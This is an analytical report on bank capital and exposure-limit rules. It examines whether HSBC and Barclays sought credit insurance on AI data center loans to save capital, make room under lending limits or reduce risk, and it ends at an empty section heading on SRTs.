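Insurers and banks have argued for years that the rules give too little credit for insurance. They object mainly to the 45 percent loss rate that banks with their own models must use for an insurer. At that rate, a bank would expect to lose 45 cents of each dollar that a failed insurer owed it. Until the end of 2026, a bank with the right permission could use its own, possibly lower, estimate. Basel 3.1 removes that option for insurers and other financial companies.

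Sixteen organizations commented on this part of the UK proposals. They pointed out that policyholders get paid before an insurer's other creditors, that insurance depends less on the economic cycle than banking does, and that insurers have their own capital rules. Some added that banks might turn to riskier kinds of protection if insurance freed less capital.

The Prudential Regulation Authority was not persuaded. It said that several of these arguments concern how likely an insurer is to fail, which banks can still estimate for themselves, rather than how much a bank would lose if it did. Ranking ahead of other creditors also helps less than it seems to, because most of what an insurer owes is owed to policyholders, which leaves little other debt to rank ahead of. The regulator also thought that any special treatment should come from an international agreement.

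The EU reached much the same result. In its version of Basel 3.1, it asked the EBA to report on how the risk of insured loans compares with the capital banks hold against them. Clifford Chance saw the report as a possible first step toward separate rules for credit insurance. The EBA published it in October 2024 and took a similar line to the UK's, according to *EBA publishes report long awaited report on the use of credit insurance*, a statement by ICISA, the credit insurers' trade body. ICISA says the UK had turned down a change for lack of evidence, because so few credit insurers have become insolvent.

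The industry is understandably frustrated that its good record prevents it from proving its case. ITFA, a trade finance association whose members include banks and insurers, made a further submission to the EBA about the fixed 45 percent. Spong (2025), in *ITFA keeps pressure on regulators to change credit risk insurance stance*, reports that ITFA was still campaigning for a far lower figure in June 2025, with new statistics and public support from senior European bankers.

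The regulators have a slightly better argument about the 45 percent. A long record of paid claims shows that healthy insurers pay, which a bank can reflect in a low estimate of the chance of default, but it shows little about what policyholders would recover from a failed insurer. The lack of failures doesn't show that 45 percent is right either. It is the standard figure for senior claims on any financial company, and nobody worked it out specifically for credit insurers.

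The dispute matters less for data center loans than the industry's effort might suggest. It doesn't affect loans on the standardized or slotting approach, where the insurer's risk weight depends on its credit rating. Even for a bank with its own model, cutting the rate from 45 percent to a hypothetical 15 percent would free only about $4 million more on the $400 million loan.

Unlike the UK, the EU has created a separate category for insurers that EU authorities regulate, so a bank there no longer has to fit them into the rules for rated companies. A UK bank still needs an insurer that has a rating or, where the rules allow, one that the bank can rate itself. An unrated insurer can avoid this requirement by putting up eligible collateral for everything it has promised to pay, but tying up that money would remove much of the appeal of insurance.

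### What HSBC and Barclays could have saved

Neither bank has published an estimate of the capital that insurance would free, but a rough range is possible for Barclays. If insurers took on $2.5 billion to $5 billion of the credit risk, and their risk weight was 20 percent, insurance could free about $130 million to $770 million of capital. The low figure is based on $2.5 billion of insured risk and the bank's own model, and the high figure on $5 billion and the standardized risk weight for construction. HSBC's possible saving is even harder to estimate because nobody has reported how much it wanted to insure.

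Those sums are large enough to make saving capital a plausible motive, and UK banks have a clear legal way to get the saving, which American banks generally lack. The timing also fits, because the higher risk weight for construction loans was about to take effect. But that weight directly affects only loans on the standardized approach, and large banks usually have lower weights for at least part of their project lending. For loans with those lower weights, a bank would probably need another reason to pay the premium, such as staying within its limit on one borrower or concern about a default.

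The list of loans each bank showed to insurers would help settle whether it mainly wanted to save capital. If it did, it would pick loans with high risk weights, such as half-built projects, and insist on insurers rated AA- or better. A bank with other worries might pay to insure a loan to a finished data center with a good tenant, where the capital saving is small.

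## Which limits on concentrated lending could have mattered?

If either bank sought insurance because of a lending limit, it was probably a limit the bank had set itself. The law also caps a bank's exposure to a single borrower, but that cap is about 20 times a $900 million loan for Barclays and about 40 times for HSBC. No report names any limit that either bank had reached.

A bank with plenty of capital may still have to refuse a profitable loan because it already has too much at stake with the same borrower or in the same industry. Insurance can then be worth buying even if it saves little capital.

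### The legal cap

UK limits on concentrated lending follow the Basel standards. A bank's exposure to one client, or to a group of connected clients, generally must not exceed 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 is CET1 capital plus certain perpetual bonds that absorb losses if the bank gets into trouble. An exposure of 10 percent or more of Tier 1 capital counts as "large", and the bank must report it to its supervisor.

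At the end of 2024, Barclays had roughly £60 billion of Tier 1 capital (about $76 billion at the exchange rate then), and HSBC had roughly $144 billion. These figures are nearly two years old, but newer ones would hardly change the comparison because the gap between the caps and a typical loan is so wide.

| | Barclays | HSBC |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, end of 2024 | about $76 billion | about $144 billion |
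| Legal cap (25%) | $19 billion | $36 billion |
| Reporting threshold (10%) | $7.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| A $900 million loan as a share of Tier 1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Barclays discussed $10 billion or more of AI debt with insurers, equal to at least 13 percent of its Tier 1 capital. If every loan depended on the same tenant, Barclays would have to report $10 billion of this debt as a large exposure, but the amount would still be below the cap.

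The cap could matter more while a bank is arranging a very large loan, because lead banks sometimes commit to the whole amount and then sell most of it. JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ spent months trying to sell parts of a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which cites the Financial Times. A commitment to half of that package would be $19 billion, which is Barclays' entire cap. Nobody has reported that Barclays or HSBC made a commitment of that size.

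The cap also applies to individual banks within a group. If the subsidiary Barclays Bank PLC had half of the group's Tier 1 capital, its own cap would be about $9.5 billion, still enough for ten loans of $900 million to one client.

### When separate projects count as one borrower

Each project has its own company, so a bank could lend to ten data centers and have ten borrowers with different owners, even though Oracle's rent repays all ten loans. The legal cap applies to the combined loans if the rules treat the borrowers as connected, and to each loan separately if they don't.

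The Basel standards treat companies as connected if one controls the other, or if they depend on each other so heavily that trouble at one would probably leave the other unable to repay. The standards list several signs of such dependence. One is that a company gets at least half of its receipts from the other. Their example is a property owner and the tenant who pays much of the rent. A project company that depends on Oracle's rent for its income fits that description closely.

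A bank can avoid adding the exposures together if it shows its supervisor that the borrower could replace the other company in time. That would be easier to show for a modest data center near a large city than for an $18 billion campus in the New Mexico desert.

The standards require banks to look for economic dependence only when their exposure to a single client exceeds 5 percent of Tier 1 capital, which is about $3.8 billion for Barclays. A bank with $900 million in each of several Oracle sites could stay below the threshold at every project company, and would have to investigate only if it also had a large exposure to Oracle itself. A careful bank would add up the loans anyway under its own policy.

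The tenant can in turn depend on its own customers. Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge* puts Oracle's contract with OpenAI at $300 billion. Early reports described a term of about five years, which would mean $60 billion a year. Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $57 billion. If the rest of Oracle's business stayed the same size, OpenAI would eventually provide about half of Oracle's receipts. On a literal reading of the Basel test, a bank might then have to treat OpenAI, Oracle and Oracle's landlords as one group.

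Microsoft also sells computing to OpenAI, but it has so much other income that it would hardly count as dependent on OpenAI under the rules. A bank that lends against leases from both Oracle and Microsoft would have two legally separate exposures, but it could lose money on both if OpenAI needed less computing than it had ordered. Banks also lend to private credit firms that finance data centers, and the Chicago Fed's *AI tail risk for banks* notes that this indirect exposure is difficult to measure with regulatory data.

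### Banks' own limits and supervisors' extra capital

Banks set their own caps on lending to individual borrowers and industries, usually far below the legal limit. They also limit how much of any single loan they will keep. Neither Barclays nor HSBC is known to have published its limit for data centers or for any hyperscaler.

Banks normally set lower exposure limits for borrowers with weaker credit ratings. After Oracle's downgrade in July 2026, a bank that had been comfortably within its limit for Oracle could have exceeded it without lending any more.

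An industry limit can catch lending that the legal cap misses. If a bank limits all data center lending to, say, $8 billion, the limit applies whether Oracle or Microsoft pays the rent. But its effect depends largely on how the bank classifies the loans. The same loans could use up one bank's limit but little of another's if the first classifies them as project finance, alongside wind farms, and the second as commercial property or technology.

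As a softer tool, the Prudential Regulation Authority can require extra capital under Pillar 2 if a bank's lending is concentrated in a few borrowers, industries or regions. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each category's share. A loan book spread evenly over ten industries scores 0.10. If one industry grows to 28 percent of the book and the others shrink to 8 percent each, the score rises to about 0.14, and the regulator may ask for more capital.

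The Pillar 2 capital requirement for concentration makes concentrated lending more expensive without forbidding any particular loan. It probably wasn't a strong reason to insure data center loans, because $10 billion is a small part of a large bank's lending and would change the bank's industry concentration score only slightly. Outsiders can't check this, because UK banks publish their total Pillar 2 requirement but not the part due to concentration.

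### How insurance makes room under a limit

Insurance moves the insured part of a bank's exposure from the borrower to the insurer. For this to apply under the legal cap, the policy generally has to meet the same conditions as for substitution in the capital rules, while each bank decides which policies count under its own limits.

Suppose a bank lends $900 million to a project company and insures 60 percent of the loan with six insurers in equal shares. Its exposure to the project falls to $360 million, and it has a $90 million exposure to each insurer.

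Suppose also that the bank limits its loans that depend on Oracle to $3 billion. Without insurance, it can make three loans of $900 million, but a fourth would exceed the limit. With 60 percent of each loan insured, eight loans use only $2.88 billion of the limit. The bank has then lent $7.2 billion, which its policy permits because insurers bear the risk on the other $4.32 billion.

The bank's exposure to the insurers also counts against its limits. If the same six companies insure all eight loans, the bank has a $720 million exposure to each insurer. Its extra lending capacity depends entirely on the insurers' ability to pay, so a cautious bank might also cap its total lending before insurance. That cap would reduce or eliminate the bank's gain from the policy.

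Protection that counts under one rule may not count under another. In IACPM (2026), a letter to American regulators, the International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers asks them to recognize a common form of SRT in their 2006 guidance on concentrated commercial property lending. The request suggests that banks can't currently count these deals as reducing their property concentration, even where the deals reduce the capital they must hold.

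Banks buy insurance to lend more while staying within their internal credit limits. In IACPM's *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026), 91 percent of 46 firms ranked this among their top three goals, and 46 percent ranked it first. Capital relief or a higher return on capital was a top-three goal for 74 percent and the main one for 33 percent. Reducing concentration in an industry or exposure to a single event was a separate option, which 46 percent ranked in their top three.

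Capital relief appears more important in the amounts insured than in the ranking. At the end of 2024, banks had bought 74 percent of their cover at least partly for capital relief and the other 26 percent only to reduce risk. According to the survey, they might not have insured the loans in the first group without that relief. Both results can hold, because a bank can seek insurance when it nears its limit on lending to a borrower, but buy it only if the capital saving helps pay the premium. The ranking also counts every firm equally, whereas the five largest users accounted for more than half of the insured amount. None of these figures is specific to data centers.

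### Signs that lenders were running out of room

In March 2026, PFI reported that some project finance bankers feared data centers would take over their entire loan books. Banks that wanted to sell loans were struggling to find buyers. The $38 billion Oracle package was still on offer at 2.5 percentage points above the benchmark. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, was paying the same margin on a one-year loan of $500 million.

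Benzinga, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that JPMorgan and other banks had trouble selling billions of dollars of loans for data centers leased to Oracle because other lenders had reached their limits on lending to a single counterparty. Some lenders avoided projects with Oracle as the tenant. This is good evidence that banks were adding up loans by tenant, whoever the formal borrower was.

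The Financial Times account cited by The Decoder describes these limits as internal. The size of the legal caps also makes that likely, at least for the biggest lenders. JPMorgan's legal cap, based on its capital at the end of 2024, would be more than $70 billion, enough for the whole $38 billion package. According to EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, debt that a bank can't sell uses up its limit for that company, so the bank has to turn down the next project.

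In an interview published in September with details of lending in Asia and the Pacific, Andrew Ashman of Barclays described banks' very high exposure. Data center loans in the region had reached about $29 billion since the start of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in الاقتصادية. DayOne, a Singapore data center company, was in talks to double an existing loan to as much as $7 billion. At $7 billion, the loan would be nearly half as large as the record $15 billion that all data centers in the region had borrowed so far in 2026.

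Other banks were already looking for ways to reduce their exposure. The newspaper reported that Crédit Agricole's investment bank had sought to sell part of a loan it had made to a Hong Kong data center, and that Morgan Stanley had considered an SRT. Ashman's colleague Richard Satchwell, who runs capital markets financing for Barclays in the region, said the bank loan market could not absorb all the money the industry was likely to need, and he wanted to steer clients toward long-term bonds.

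Barclays earns fees from selling bonds, so Satchwell had a commercial reason to say that bank lending would fall short. But the attempted loan sales support his claim, and bankers who arrange loans are well placed to know when other banks start turning them down.

The regional totals can't show how close any one bank was to its limit. A $15 billion market is small compared with the combined capital of the banks that lend in it. Banks get close to their limits when a few of them make most of the loans, or when many loans depend on the same tenant, and the totals aren't broken down by lender or tenant.

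A limit on lending to one industry could easily have mattered at Barclays, given how much debt it discussed with insurers. Such a limit seems less likely to have mattered at HSBC, which says its data center exposure is small, unless HSBC had set it very low. A limit on lending to one borrower or tenant is more plausible at HSBC, because one or two large loans could reach it.

### American banks as a test

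Duarte and Johnson reported that American banks were increasingly using insurance. These banks generally get no capital relief from it, so they must have another reason to buy it.

The obstacle to capital relief is the definition of an "eligible guarantor", because an American bank can count a guarantee for capital purposes only if it comes from one. Governments and banks generally qualify. An insurer must meet three conditions, which IACPM and ITFA (2026) set out in a joint letter to the regulators. It must have unsecured, investment-grade bonds outstanding. Its finances must not tend to weaken along with the loans it guarantees. And credit protection must not be its main business, a condition that excludes specialist bond insurers.

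Large general insurers usually fail the bond requirement because the group's parent or another affiliate borrows from investors, while separate subsidiaries issue the policies, as the Texel Group (2026), a credit insurance broker, explains. A subsidiary with no bonds of its own doesn't qualify, even if it is rated AA-. Regulators can't use the rating instead, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made them remove outside credit ratings from their rules, as the RAA, an American trade body for reinsurers, points out.

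The American legal cap on exposure to one counterparty appears to use the same definition of a guarantor. If so, insurance from these companies doesn't help a bank stay under that cap either, and any limits that American banks use this insurance to manage must be ones they set themselves.

A bank worried about defaults would also buy insurance without capital relief, so American purchases aren't conclusive evidence that a bank has reached a lending limit.

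It's also unclear how much insurance American banks buy. The account of growing demand includes no figures, and its named source is Azi Larsen of the broker Marsh. She told Bloomberg that finding new ways to manage the risk had become "mission critical" for lenders, but a broker has reason to say that in any market.

Older figures show how much the lack of capital relief matters. The ten largest users of credit insurance in the IACPM survey held 77 percent of all insured exposure in June 2025, and all ten were based in Europe or Asia. Firms in the Americas ranked insurance fifth among their tools for reducing credit risk, while those in Asia and the Pacific ranked it first. IACPM's *Global Banks Cite Credit Risk Insurance* (2026) attributes the low use in North America to the capital rules. Exposure limits are evidently enough to make banks buy some insurance, but a large market seems to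 need capital relief as well.

Either capital relief or a problem with lending limits could have been enough reason for HSBC and Barclays to start the talks. Both banks can get the capital relief that American banks lack, so it isn't possible to tell from their interest in insurance alone whether they also had a problem with limits.

### The Federal Reserve's decision

Larsen hoped that Marsh's lobbying would bring "a positive answer" from American regulators by the end of 2026. In their March 2026 proposals, the regulators had kept the requirement for outstanding bonds but asked what might replace it.

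IACPM and ITFA suggested accepting an investment-grade insurer if its controlling company has investment-grade bonds. The Texel Group wanted bonds from any affiliate to count, with wording meant to include the syndicates at Lloyd's of London. The two trade bodies reported that more than 90 percent of the large American banks and foreign-owned subsidiaries they surveyed in May would be interested in insurance if the definition changed. They didn't say how many had answered, and expressing interest didn't commit a bank to buying insurance.

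Changing the definition would do little without lower risk weights. The existing American standardized approach gives ordinary companies, including insurers, a weight of 100 percent, so replacing a corporate borrower's weight with an insurer's leaves it unchanged. The proposals would let the largest banks apply a 65 percent weight to companies they judge to be investment grade, but they would have to judge the borrower without considering collateral or the structure of the deal. IACPM objected that a company set up for one purpose has little else to judge. Many data center borrowers would probably not qualify for the lower weight for that reason.

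If an American bank insures 60 percent of a $400 million loan with a risk weight of 100 percent, and the insurer qualifies for a weight of 65 percent, the bank's risk-weighted assets fall by 35 percent of $240 million, or $84 million. For a UK bank with the same loan and an insurer weighted at 20 percent, they would fall by $192 million. Even if Marsh got what it wanted, insurance would probably still save more capital in London than in New York.

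As of 6 December 2026, the Federal Reserve had not decided whether to grant relief. Its board was due to vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites the official meeting notice. If the rules grant relief, American banks will have the same mixture of motives as HSBC and Barclays, and their purchases will no longer help distinguish those motives.

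## Did the banks want to lend more or to reduce what they had?

Barclays probably wanted insurance so that it could keep lending. HSBC seems more likely to have been trimming its data center loans, but that judgment depends heavily on one brief report of a loan sale.

A bank can use the same insurance to lend more or to reduce its risk, so outsiders can't tell which it will do when it signs the first policy. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of data center loans and insures half of each, which leaves $5 billion at its own risk. It can stop there, or it can lend another $10 billion and insure half of that too. It would then have twice as much in loans, with the same $10 billion at risk as before it bought any insurance.

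### The business on offer

Claims Journal cites an April 2025 forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that global spending on data centers will reach $6.7 trillion by 2030. About $5.2 trillion of that was for AI, with scenarios ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion depending on how fast demand for computing capacity grew. Roughly 60 percent of the AI spending would go to chips and other computing equipment, which many construction loans don't cover.

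Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, gave a higher forecast in mid-September 2026. According to now財經, it expected cumulative investment in AI infrastructure to approach $9 trillion by 2031 as hyperscalers kept raising their capital spending. It also thought their need for outside finance could grow further in 2027, because their cash flow would not cover all their projects. The two forecasts end in different years and cover different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much expectations rose.

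Forecasts of borrowing matter more to a bank than forecasts of spending. 高 reports that JPMorgan expected the investment-grade debt market to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, and high-yield bonds and leveraged loans to provide about $350 billion more. According to the same article, the five largest American cloud companies plan combined capital spending of more than $750 billion for 2026 and perhaps $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. If those numbers are roughly right, debt investors would pay for a little under half of the boom.

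All of these forecasts assume that technology companies carry out their plans, but the loans banks had already made were large. Three Oracle projects, in New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin, raised more than $56 billion of construction debt from dozens of banks in 2025, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). At that scale, a bank with no room for more loans in late 2026 could expect to turn away a lot of business.

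### What a bank earns by staying in

At the margin of 2.5 percentage points that the lenders were discussing, a $900 million share of the New Mexico loan would earn a bank $22.5 million a year above the benchmark rate. If the bank insured 60 percent of its share and gave the insurers half of the margin on that part, it would keep $15.75 million a year and bear the borrower's risk on only $360 million. Its annual income above the benchmark would rise from 2.5 cents to about 4.4 cents for each dollar at risk. As long as the insurers pay their claims, a bank can profit by making large loans and insuring most of each one.

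Lending also brings in other work. The borrower pays an upfront fee, usually buys interest rate swaps to fix its costs, and later needs a bank to sell the bonds that repay the loan. A group led by Morgan Stanley planned this sequence for a campus in Hubbard, Texas, which Anthropic will rent with a guarantee from Google. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankernas AI-larm* that the banks meant to refinance the $15 billion of debt in the bond market as soon as the developer had drawn the loans. That would reduce their exposure to AI and make room for new lending.

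The hyperscalers are also valuable clients. They had sold almost $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by about the start of October, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*. At an assumed fee of 0.4 percent, the banks that handled the sales would have earned about $640 million. A bank that stops lending to the companies building data centers for these clients may find it harder to win work on their bond sales.

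The Texas plan also shows that a bank can sell a loan it still has confidence in. The lead banks in New Mexico had always planned to sell parts of their loan, as Bloomberg reported at the time, but in 2026 they found too few buyers. By August, banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt on Oracle-linked projects, Colliander writes, citing the Financial Times.

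This suggests a motive somewhere between lending more and pulling back. A bank that had planned to keep $300 million of a loan but was stuck with $900 million might insure the other $600 million just to get back to the amount it had planned.

### The New Mexico loan loses value

In mid-September 2026, banks in the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, quoted the New Mexico loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to ifeng's *科技巨头，爆雷* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. At those prices the whole loan was worth $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. Attempts to sell it more widely had stalled, and banks held more Oracle-linked debt than they had planned.

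The main reason was concern about Oracle's own borrowing and its weaker credit after the July downgrade. Oracle expected capital spending of up to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year and thought it could recover at most $25 billion of that from customers. OpenAI, the intended user of the site, also needed outside money. In a private presentation in July, it forecast that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in, even with annual revenue growing from $36 billion to $350 billion.

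These quotes came several days before the news that Oracle had sent its force majeure notice over power for the site, so the notice can't explain them. The notice raised a new question for lenders because, according to Reuters' source, the contract made Oracle responsible for securing power. The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle said the notice did not mean it was leaving the project.

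Blue Owl, the owner, would be the first to lose money from a delay. The Reuters source said Blue Owl earns 9 percent a year on its roughly $3 billion stake during development and expects about 11 percent after completion. Each year of delay would therefore cost it about $60 million in postponed income. According to 董, people familiar with the loan told The Information that it was well structured for the lenders and that Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never got power. But one banker expected the notice to make some banks demand stricter terms or reconsider the risk.

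By mid-November, people involved in loan sales expected the New Mexico debt to fetch only about 85 cents on the dollar, 星島日報 reports, citing the Financial Times. At that price, the loan would be worth $2.7 billion less than its face value.

### Who was selling

ING, a Dutch bank, was the most visible seller. On 5 November Bloomberg reported that a bank was auctioning about a dozen data center loans worth some $500 million, with sealed bids due by 19 November. Bloomberg later identified the bank as ING, which had not confirmed that it was the seller. Ehsan (2026) explains in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that the size of the package was unusual because banks usually sell loans quietly and one at a time.

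Only $25 million of the package was New Mexico debt. The rest included loans to the data center companies CyrusOne, EdgeConneX and Vantage. If ING had been worried only about New Mexico, it could have sold just that debt, so it more likely wanted to reduce its lending to the whole industry. Nobody involved had called any of the loans impaired. Ehsan notes that a bank might sell to cut its exposure to one sector or to free up capital.

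The French bank Societe Generale was trying to sell about $300 million of loans for Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin sites, which banks were still quoting above 90 cents on the dollar. The people who described the two banks' sales to the Financial Times called them mainly portfolio management rather than a rush to escape failing loans. Sellers have good reason to say this, because buyers offer less to someone who seems desperate. But the sales had been going on for months, and concern about the quality of the loans was only part of the reported reason for speeding them up. Banks were also tidying their balance sheets before year-end, and the Democrats' large midterm gains had raised fears of tighter rules for American data centers.

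The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had also started reviewing banks' exposure to data center loans by mid-November. The Bank of England supervises both Barclays and HSBC. A review gives them a reason to show that they are controlling the risk, even if they think the loans are sound.

### Why a sound loan can be cheap

A buyer who expects full repayment may still refuse to pay full price, because other loans and bonds offer a better return. Suppose the benchmark rate is 4 percent, so the New Mexico loan pays 6.5 percent. A buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar and is fully repaid after three years earns about 10.5 percent a year. If the borrower uses both extensions and repays after five years, the buyer earns about 9 percent a year. The discount could simply be needed to attract investors who already have plenty of Oracle debt to choose from.

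If the discount instead reflects only expected losses, buyers would have to think the chance of default was about 36 percent at a price of 90 cents and 55 percent at 85, assuming the 27.5 percent average loss in the Moody's data. The normal default rate for young projects was about 1 percent a year. A half-built desert campus might lose much more of its value than an average project, but even with a 60 percent loss, the implied chance of default is 17 percent at 90 cents and 25 percent at 85.

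Those probabilities seem too high, given that Oracle reportedly can't end the lease and could still raise money. It sold $20 billion of shares and bonds on 3 November, according to Ehsan. So expected default probably explains only part of the discount.

The Texas and Wisconsin loans also have Oracle as the tenant, but those sites don't have the same trouble with power, and banks quoted the loans above 90 cents on the dollar when New Mexico was at about 85. That suggests New Mexico's own problems lowered its price by at least 5 cents. Its price fell by about that much between September and November, after the force majeure notice. The rest of the discount probably came from things the three loans share, including Oracle's credit rating, rising interest rates and the large amount of Oracle-linked debt for sale.

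Oracle's partners raised at least $72 billion of debt for data centers in three packages, according to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund*. Many of the natural buyers of this debt had limits on how much they could lend against Oracle's rent, so a seller had to find a new buyer or cut the price.

Prices elsewhere in the market also point to oversupply. In 2026, investors raised the extra yield they demanded on hyperscalers' bonds by about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points for investment-grade bonds in general, according to 董. Yet few investors expect Google or Microsoft to default. The record in the measure of Meta's credit risk also fits oversupply, because investors were reacting to the prospect of more debt. Similarly, when Pablo Salame of Citadel complained about a jammed market, he was talking about passing on risk, not about defaults.

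Developers with weaker credit had to pay more. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with a 7.875 percent coupon, and had to promise to repay some of the debt in installments. Bloomberg reported that the bonds for Oracle's Michigan site sold in April at 98.75 cents with a 7.5 percent coupon, which works out to a yield of about 7.6 percent. According to Morgan Stanley data, all four high-yield data center bonds sold since July came at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. No major deal had been withdrawn by around the start of October, and one fund manager told The Information that what they had seen so far was mainly concessions to investors.

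Oversupply is still dangerous for a construction lender, because even a project with a paying tenant can default if investors already hold too much of this debt to refinance its loan. Some projects were already close to having this problem. 董 notes that a project that needs to return 12 percent makes no financial sense if its debt costs nearly as much. A bank could therefore believe that its loans were good and the market was only oversupplied, and still think it should buy insurance.

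### How to tell expansion from retreat

| | A bank that wants to lend more | A bank that wants to reduce its risk |
|---|---|---|
| New lending after the hedge | Continues, often with the same clients | Slows or stops, and old loans run off |
| Loans it offers to insurers | Sound loans that use a lot of capital or room under a limit, and loans it is about to make | Existing loans that depend on weak tenants, late projects or difficult refinancing |
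| Share of each loan it keeps | Enough to earn a good income, with cover set by how much room it needs | As little as insurers allow |

New lending is the best test because it shows how a bank used the lending capacity it gained. JPMorgan and Citigroup appear to be expanding. In November, both were seeking investors to share the risk on AI loans, with the stated aim of lending more, while taking part in a $6.6 billion loan related to Bridge Data Centres, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*. Societe Generale seems to be cutting back. It was selling loans and had become more cautious about making new ones, even though it had led the $7.1 billion financing of the first Stargate site. Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mitsubishi UFJ, two of the lead banks in New Mexico, had also grown more selective.

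The choice of loans is harder to interpret. A worried bank would most like to insure its worst loans, but it has to tell insurers what it knows, and they can refuse or charge a very high premium. After September, few insurers would have taken on the New Mexico loan without asking about power. Insurance is therefore more useful to a bank that fears trouble later than to one whose loan is already in trouble. Barclays or HSBC could have been worried about the industry even if it had offered only healthy loans.

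The share of the risk a bank keeps is the weakest evidence of its motive, since insurers always insist that it keep some. A request for 90 percent cover would suggest that the bank wanted to reduce its existing exposure, but a request for 50 or 60 percent is consistent with either aim.

### Barclays

The unnamed people who presumably told Bloomberg that Barclays wanted room for more lending may have had an interest in describing it that way. Admitting doubts about $10 billion of loans would have worried shareholders and made insurers charge more. But wanting to lend more makes commercial sense. Barclays earns fees from selling bonds, and a bank that makes the construction loan has a better chance of selling the long-term bonds that replace it.

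The press also did not name Barclays among the banks selling data center loans in October and November. If Barclays had urgently wanted to reduce its risk, it could have sold some of its better loans for more than 90 cents on the dollar. But it would have lost up to 10 cents on each dollar, and a moderately worried bank might have preferred to see what insurers would charge.

Barclays wanted more than 50 percent cover on some loans, but that doesn't show whether it wanted to lend more or to reduce what it had. The size of the request suggests that Barclays had more of this debt than it was comfortable with. Yet even if insurers took half of the risk on all $10 billion, Barclays would keep the other half, which is a lot for a bank that has lost confidence in the industry. It may have wanted to reduce its risk on existing loans so that it could make new ones to the same clients.

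Barclays' lending in 2027 will be better evidence of its aim than anything it has said. If it buys the insurance and then becomes a lead bank on new data center loans, it probably did want to lend more, as reported. If it stops taking part in such loans, it was probably more worried than the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested.

### HSBC

HSBC said data center loans mattered little to its growth, so it had less reason to want room for more of them. It could still have wanted room for other infrastructure loans, which would fit its later decision to ask insurers about a wider series of projects.

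The best evidence that the banks wanted to reduce what they had is HSBC's loan sale. EconoTimes reports that HSBC sold a $300 million financing position linked to one of Oracle's Stargate data centers for about 85 cents on the dollar. If HSBC had carried the position at face value, it lost about $45 million. The article doesn't date the sale, cite a source for it or name the site. The site is most likely the one in New Mexico, because the price matches what people expected for that site's loans in November, and Oracle's Texas and Wisconsin loans were trading higher.

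A bank that only needs room to lend more would normally sell something at a smaller discount. Accepting 85 cents on the dollar suggests that HSBC wanted to get rid of this loan or thought its price would fall further. The loan might also have belonged to a trading desk, which routinely buys and sells loans and takes losses on some of them. In that case, the sale would be weak evidence of the bank's lending plans.

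HSBC's search for protection is weaker evidence that it was worried, because the bank hedges ordinary loans too. In October 2025 it was planning a risk transfer on about £3 billion of investment-grade and high-yield corporate loans, according to Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Plans Risk Transfer Linked to £3 Billion of Corporate Loans* (2025). That pool was several times the size of the data center pool it was discussing a year later. The spokesperson's description of the 2026 plans as normal portfolio management is consistent with this history.

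HSBC may also have had different purposes for the sale and the insurance talks, selling a loan it no longer wanted and seeking insurance on loans it was content to keep. Once it had sold the loan, it no longer held it to insure, and insurers would have been reluctant to cover that loan anyway.

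## Why insurance and not a loan sale or a risk transfer to investors?

Insurance suits a bank that wants to keep a few very large loans but worries about losing a lot on one of them. For a pool of many ordinary loans, a significant risk transfer (SRT) usually frees more capital for the same cost. A bank that no longer wants to hold a loan has to sell it.

Inexperience with SRTs can't explain why HSBC and Barclays approached insurers about data centers. In October 2026 Barclays and Societe Generale were leading European banks to record levels of SRTs on corporate loans (Buttle, 2026, *Barclays, SocGen lead European banks to new corporate SRT highs*). A month later HSBC was preparing two SRTs on about $7 billion of loans to large companies in the US and Asia (Hedgeweek, *Santander and Goldman Sachs prepare SRT deals backed by corporate loans*).

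### Selling the loan or hedging the tenant

A loan buyer pays cash and bears all later losses on the part it buys. Of the three options, only a sale gives the bank all of that cash to lend again. But the bank gives up the interest, takes a loss if the price is below face value, and may weaken its relationship with the client. Selling $600 million of loans at 90 cents on the dollar, close to what banks were quoting for some Oracle-linked debt that autumn, would mean an immediate loss of $60 million.

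Large sales can also be slow. In May 2026 MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that banks had already spent more than six months distributing the $38 billion Oracle package. ING's reported auction of about $500 million was much quicker, with bids due two weeks after the first news of it.

A bank can keep the loan and buy a credit default swap, a derivative that pays out if a named company defaults on its debt. It can buy a swap on a large company such as Oracle within days, but dealers rarely trade swaps on a company that owns a single data center. The bank therefore has to hedge the tenant, such as Oracle, instead of the borrower, and the swap pays nothing if the project fails while the tenant stays solvent. Because the swap doesn't cover the borrower, it normally doesn't reduce the capital the bank must hold against the loan.

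Banks seem to have bought this protection anyway. Construction lenders were likely a key driver of the rising cost of protection on Oracle, according to a Morgan Stanley research report cited in *Morgan Stanley considers offloading some of its data-center exposure* (Duarte, Seligson and Scigliuzzo, 2025). By December 2025 that cost was the highest since the global financial crisis (Bloomberg Law, *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI’s Borrowing Binge*, 2025). A bank that waited until 2026 to hedge Oracle was buying protection that many others had already bought.

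### How an SRT works

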